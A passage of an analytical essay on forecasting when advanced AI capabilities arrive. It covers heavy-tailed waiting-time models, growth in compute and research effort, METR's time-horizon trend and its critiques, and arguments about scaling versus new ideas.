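If a team looking for an idea has a constant success rate of λ a year, the chance that it still hasn't found the idea after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), so the distribution of waiting times has a thin tail.

Usually nobody knows the rate at which a problem is likely to be solved. Suppose half of the problems in a field are easy, with a rate of 10% a year, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 0.1%. After 50 years, researchers will have solved more than 99% of the easy problems but only 5% of the hard ones. About 48% of the problems will remain, and nearly all of them will be hard. A long wait is therefore evidence that a problem is hard and will take much longer to solve.

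Real problems have more than two levels of difficulty. Suppose the rates average 5% a year and follow an exponential distribution, so that low rates are more common than high ones. Averaging over all the possible rates gives

S(*t*) = ∫ 20e^(−20λ) × e^(−λ*t*) dλ = 1/(1 + *t*/20),

where S(*t*) is the chance that the idea is still missing after *t* years. This is the heavy-tailed formula from the first section, with a median of 20 years. One case in ten takes more than 180 years, and one in a hundred takes more than 1,980. Each problem has a thin tail by itself, so the heavy tail comes entirely from not knowing how hard the problem is.

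The result depends on the forecaster treating very low rates as possible. If the forecaster were sure that every problem had a rate of at least 1% a year, and kept the average at 5%, the 99th percentile would be about 230 years.

Bergal's record of mathematical conjectures seems to contradict the formula. If conjectures vary a lot in difficulty, mathematicians should settle old ones at a lower rate than new ones, but Bergal found a roughly constant rate. This may be because the number of mathematicians grew while the conjectures were open.

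### What growing effort does

Suppose the problems are as hard as before, but researchers' effort grows by 25% a year. Measured in years of work at the starting pace, the total effort after *t* years is (e^(*gt*) − 1)/*g*, where *g* is ln 1.25, or about 0.223. Ten years of growing effort therefore equal about 37 years at the starting pace. Substituting the total effort for *t* in the earlier formula gives the second row of the table. The last two rows show the results if the growth ends after ten years.

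| Yearly effort | Half of cases solved by | 90% solved by | 99% solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 20 years | 180 years | 1,980 years |
| Grows 25% a year | 7.6 years | 17 years | 27 years |
| Grows for ten years, then stays level | 7.6 years | 25 years | 219 years |
| Grows for ten years, then drops back to the original level | 7.6 years | 153 years | 1,953 years |

With constant effort, a problem that needs ten times as much work takes ten times as long, but if effort grows by 25% a year, it takes only about ten years longer because much more work gets done in later years. After a while, the chance that the problem is still unsolved falls by a fifth every year, so the distribution of arrival times has a thin tail.

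The third row has the same median as the second, but a much longer tail. About 35% of cases are still unsolved when growth stops, and these include most of the hardest problems. From then on, a problem that needs ten times the work once again takes nearly ten times as long.

The tail would be just as thin if the effort came from researchers looking for a new idea and their number grew by 25% a year. The tail is thin because the effort that counts toward the goal keeps growing, whether that effort goes into computation or the search for ideas.

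Scale has a practical advantage over insight because companies can buy chips faster than universities can train scientists. If effort grows by only 5% a year, which is more realistic for a research field, the median arrival time is 14 years and the 99th percentile is 94 years.

Extra effort also has to produce extra progress. Ten teams that try the same approach may achieve little more than one. If yearly progress grows only as the square root of yearly effort, 25% growth in effort produces about 12% growth in progress, and the 99th percentile of arrival time rises from 27 years to 48. In some fields, extra effort hardly speeds up progress. For example, a seismologist with a thousand times as much computing power still has to wait for the next large earthquake.

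### A compute threshold

Now suppose researchers already have a method that will work once effective compute reaches *R* times its present level. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, the wait is log₁₀(*R*)/log₁₀(*G*) years, as in the earlier calculation for Bio Anchors.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If a forecaster estimates that the method needs 100,000 times as much as today, the predicted wait is five years. If that estimate is ten times too low, the actual wait is six years. Even a forecaster who knows only that the requirement is between a thousand and a hundred billion times today's level can predict that the method will arrive in 3 to 11 years.

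Errors in the growth rate are more serious. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.2 a year instead of 10, each year adds only half an order of magnitude, and the five-year wait becomes ten. These errors matter most for distant goals because they multiply the whole wait, while an error in the requirement adds a fixed number of years.

### When scale is not enough

The formula assumes the method will eventually work. Suppose a forecaster thinks it probably will, and that if it does, the result is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. But there is some chance the method also needs an idea that more compute won't supply. If so, researchers look for the idea with constant effort, and the heavy-tailed formula with a median of 20 years applies.

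| Chance that an idea is missing | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 years | 9 years | 9.9 years |
| 5% | 5.2 years | 9.3 years | 80 years |
| 20% | 5.7 years | 20 years | 380 years |
| 50% | 7.3 years | 80 years | 980 years |

Two forecasters who put this chance at 5% and 20% have medians only six months apart, but their 99th percentiles differ by 300 years. Their disagreement would also be hard to settle, because they expect nearly the same things to happen over the next few years.

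AI experts seem to have this kind of doubt, or to expect growth to slow. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. If effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout, it would increase by a factor of 10^26 between 2039 and 2065. The experts are unlikely to be this unsure about the amount of compute alone.

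The tail is therefore thin only if more compute produces the ability people want, forecasters can measure progress toward it, and growth lasts long enough.

### From loss to abilities

Developers can predict very well how one measure of a language model, its *loss*, improves with scale. The model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and the loss measures how badly it does this. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the computing power used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that these scaling laws have mostly held.

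But people want a low loss for the capabilities that come with it, so a forecaster who knows exactly what the loss will be in 2030 still has to know what an AI with that loss can do.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly ever add two three-digit numbers, but the largest usually could. Wei and colleagues called these abilities *emergent*, meaning that someone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them.

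Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how people scored the tests. For example, a model that has to write a ten-digit number might get no credit unless every digit is right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The number of fully correct answers stays near zero at first, then rises rapidly. Someone who counted correct digits instead would have seen steady improvement from the start and could have predicted the rise.

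This is a good reason to look for a smoother measure, but it doesn't make every ability predictable. A customer who needs the whole number can't use an answer with only eight correct digits. The forecaster also has to choose the smoother measure in advance, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for something like good scientific judgment. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published results in 2025 and found that performance on particular tests followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend.

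Newer training methods may be less predictable still. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, Patel said that training on text had followed a relationship almost like a law of physics, and that he knew of none as clean for later methods. Companies now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, whose results depend on which problems developers choose for training.

### METR's time horizon

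METR's time horizon combines many tasks, so a sudden jump on any one of them hardly affects the total. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, which took from one second to 30 hours, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. For each AI, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the time a person needs, and took the horizon to be the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

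OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and its o3 model, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over the long run, time horizons doubled about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of this trend than in any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, it would overestimate every model's horizon, which would raise the whole line without making it steeper.

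Later checks support this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. In a note on its own methods, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often changes the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Excluding its public tasks lowered the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.

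These errors have little effect on dates, even though they look large. The table converts them using a doubling time of four months, which is close to the recent pace.

| Possible error | Change in the horizon | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| METR should have left out the public tasks | 12 hours becomes about 7 | 3 months later |
| The tasks were too easy or too hard | A factor of 2 | 4 months either way |
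| The human times were wrong | A factor of 2.3 | 5 months either way |
| Every horizon was ten times too long | A factor of 10 | 13 months later |

Kwa and colleagues used the trend to estimate when AI would manage software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that this interval left out most of their uncertainty, because they had calculated it by assuming that the trend would continue and that results on these tasks would carry over to real work.

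The trend soon sped up. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of staying below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of exceeding about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But even that range covers only about 15 months of progress at the recent pace, so the change in slope mattered more than the measurement noise.

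It is also unclear whether equal distances on METR's graph are equally hard to cover. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But a forecaster who extends the line to tasks lasting weeks or months assumes that the next stretch will be about as hard as the last, and there is little data on this. When METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, it had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 that lasted at least eight hours, and had to estimate the rest.

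METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, AI was still improving exponentially on checkable tasks but did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the tests useful.

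Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. If those factors stay the same, the delay is less than two years, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings.

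But Naam also found that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This would be a much bigger problem for a trend forecast. A goal ten doublings away takes a little over three years to reach if the horizon doubles every four months, but ten years if it doubles once a year. Four months is a short time over which to measure a slope, and Naam discusses the objections that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead. Even so, forecasters most need the slope of progress in real work, which METR's graph doesn't measure directly.

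### How long the growth can last

The thin tail also disappears if effort stops growing before the result arrives. Spending on AI can't grow at its recent pace forever. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra expected companies to spend tens of billions of dollars on a single training run within three or four years. If a run costs $30 billion and the cost triples every year, a run five years later would cost about $7.3 trillion, nearly a quarter of annual US GDP.

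Effective compute could still grow after spending levels off, because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The middle row of the table shows the case where a fixed budget buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports. In the last row, algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year.

| Situation | Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if the requirement is ten times too low |
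|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 10.7× | 1 year |
| Spending levels off | 4.2× | 1.6 years |
| Progress in algorithms slows too | 1.8× | 3.8 years |

The last row is a serious possibility, since Erdil expected software progress to slow along with growth in computing power. Davidson suggests this might happen because some better algorithms may only work, or only show an advantage, in very large training runs, so researchers might not find them if the runs stopped growing.

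Participants in the dialogue used *compute overhang* to mean the growth that companies could still get just by buying more of the available chips. Habryka pointed out that, because of this overhang, a forecast should put less probability on AGI arriving in a middle period than on it arriving either soon or considerably later. It will come soon if the remaining money and chips are enough to reach it, and later if it needs faster chips or much better algorithms.

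Suppose the effective compute required is equally likely to be any whole number of orders of magnitude above today's level, from one to ten. Effective compute grows tenfold a year for four years and then only doubles each year. It reaches the first four possible levels in years 1 to 4. After that, each order of magnitude takes 3.3 years, so it reaches the fifth level in year 7 and the tenth in year 24. The chance of success is therefore 40% in the first four years but only 10% in the next four.

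In this example, four years without success should make the forecaster more pessimistic. At the start, the median wait is about 9 years. When the surge ends without a result, the median remaining wait is almost 12 years. With steady tenfold growth, the forecaster would have had at most six years left.

Participants in the dialogue disagreed mainly about how much probability to put on the early part. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI could do the remote jobs before the fastest phase of spending ended, which she expected in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would arrive before the overhang ran out. A fairly small disagreement about the compute requirement can therefore lead to a large one about the date if the requirement is close to what companies can reach during the surge.

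Reinforcement learning may have had a surge of its own. If a company raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing budget from 1% to 50%, the computing power used for it grows 50-fold without any new chips. After that, that amount can only grow about as fast as the whole budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a response to METR's January update, predicts that progress will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

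By November 2026, this slowdown hadn't shown up at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI R&D there was moving at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. At these speeds, a goal that was two years away at the old pace would be between 8 and 18 months away. But outsiders can't easily check the finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

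Davidson thinks the result rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already prevents better researchers from speeding up progress, but he still finds it plausible that one will later. If so, AI would add a large amount of research effort that would soon stop contributing to progress, and the forecast would resemble one of the last two rows in the table on effort.

### Sutskever and the age of research

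Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks ideas are once again the limiting factor. In the interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Scaling attracted companies because it was a low-risk investment. They knew that more data and computing power would produce a better model, whereas paying researchers to look for new ideas might produce nothing.

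He thought this period was ending because the supply of training text is finite and because he didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. In his view, the fundamental problem is that AI models generalize much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but later has a less successful career than a student who practiced for 100 hours and also did well.

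Sutskever also argued that important ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the image program that started the boom in neural networks in 2012, used two graphics processors. The original experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used at most 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Researchers may therefore need large experiments to recognize the value of an idea they could develop with small ones.

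Sutskever stands to gain from this argument, because his company had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest competitors. There is also little sign that a shortage of ideas slowed AI progress in the following year. But the claim could be true of the step from today's systems to ones that learn as well as people, and a forecaster who takes it seriously should raise their estimate of the chance that an idea is missing. In the earlier example, raising that estimate from 5% to 20% hardly changes the median but moves the 99th percentile from 80 years to 380.

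That calculation assumed constant effort on the missing idea, which may be too pessimistic. Sutskever complained that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving everyone doing the same thing and more companies than ideas. If companies now believe that research is the bottleneck, they have a strong reason to spend more on it. If there is a 20% chance that an idea is missing, and effort on it grows by 25% a year, the 99th percentile falls from 380 years to about 20.

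AI systems could supply much of this effort themselves. The mathematical results of 2026 show that computing power can now produce some kinds of ideas, at least when a computer can check them. If an AI could find Sutskever's missing principle in the same way, finding it would become a problem of scale. But judging whether a new way of learning generalizes better takes longer than checking a proof and may require large experiments. If AI gets much better at judging this, even a forecast that depends on a missing idea could have a thin tail.
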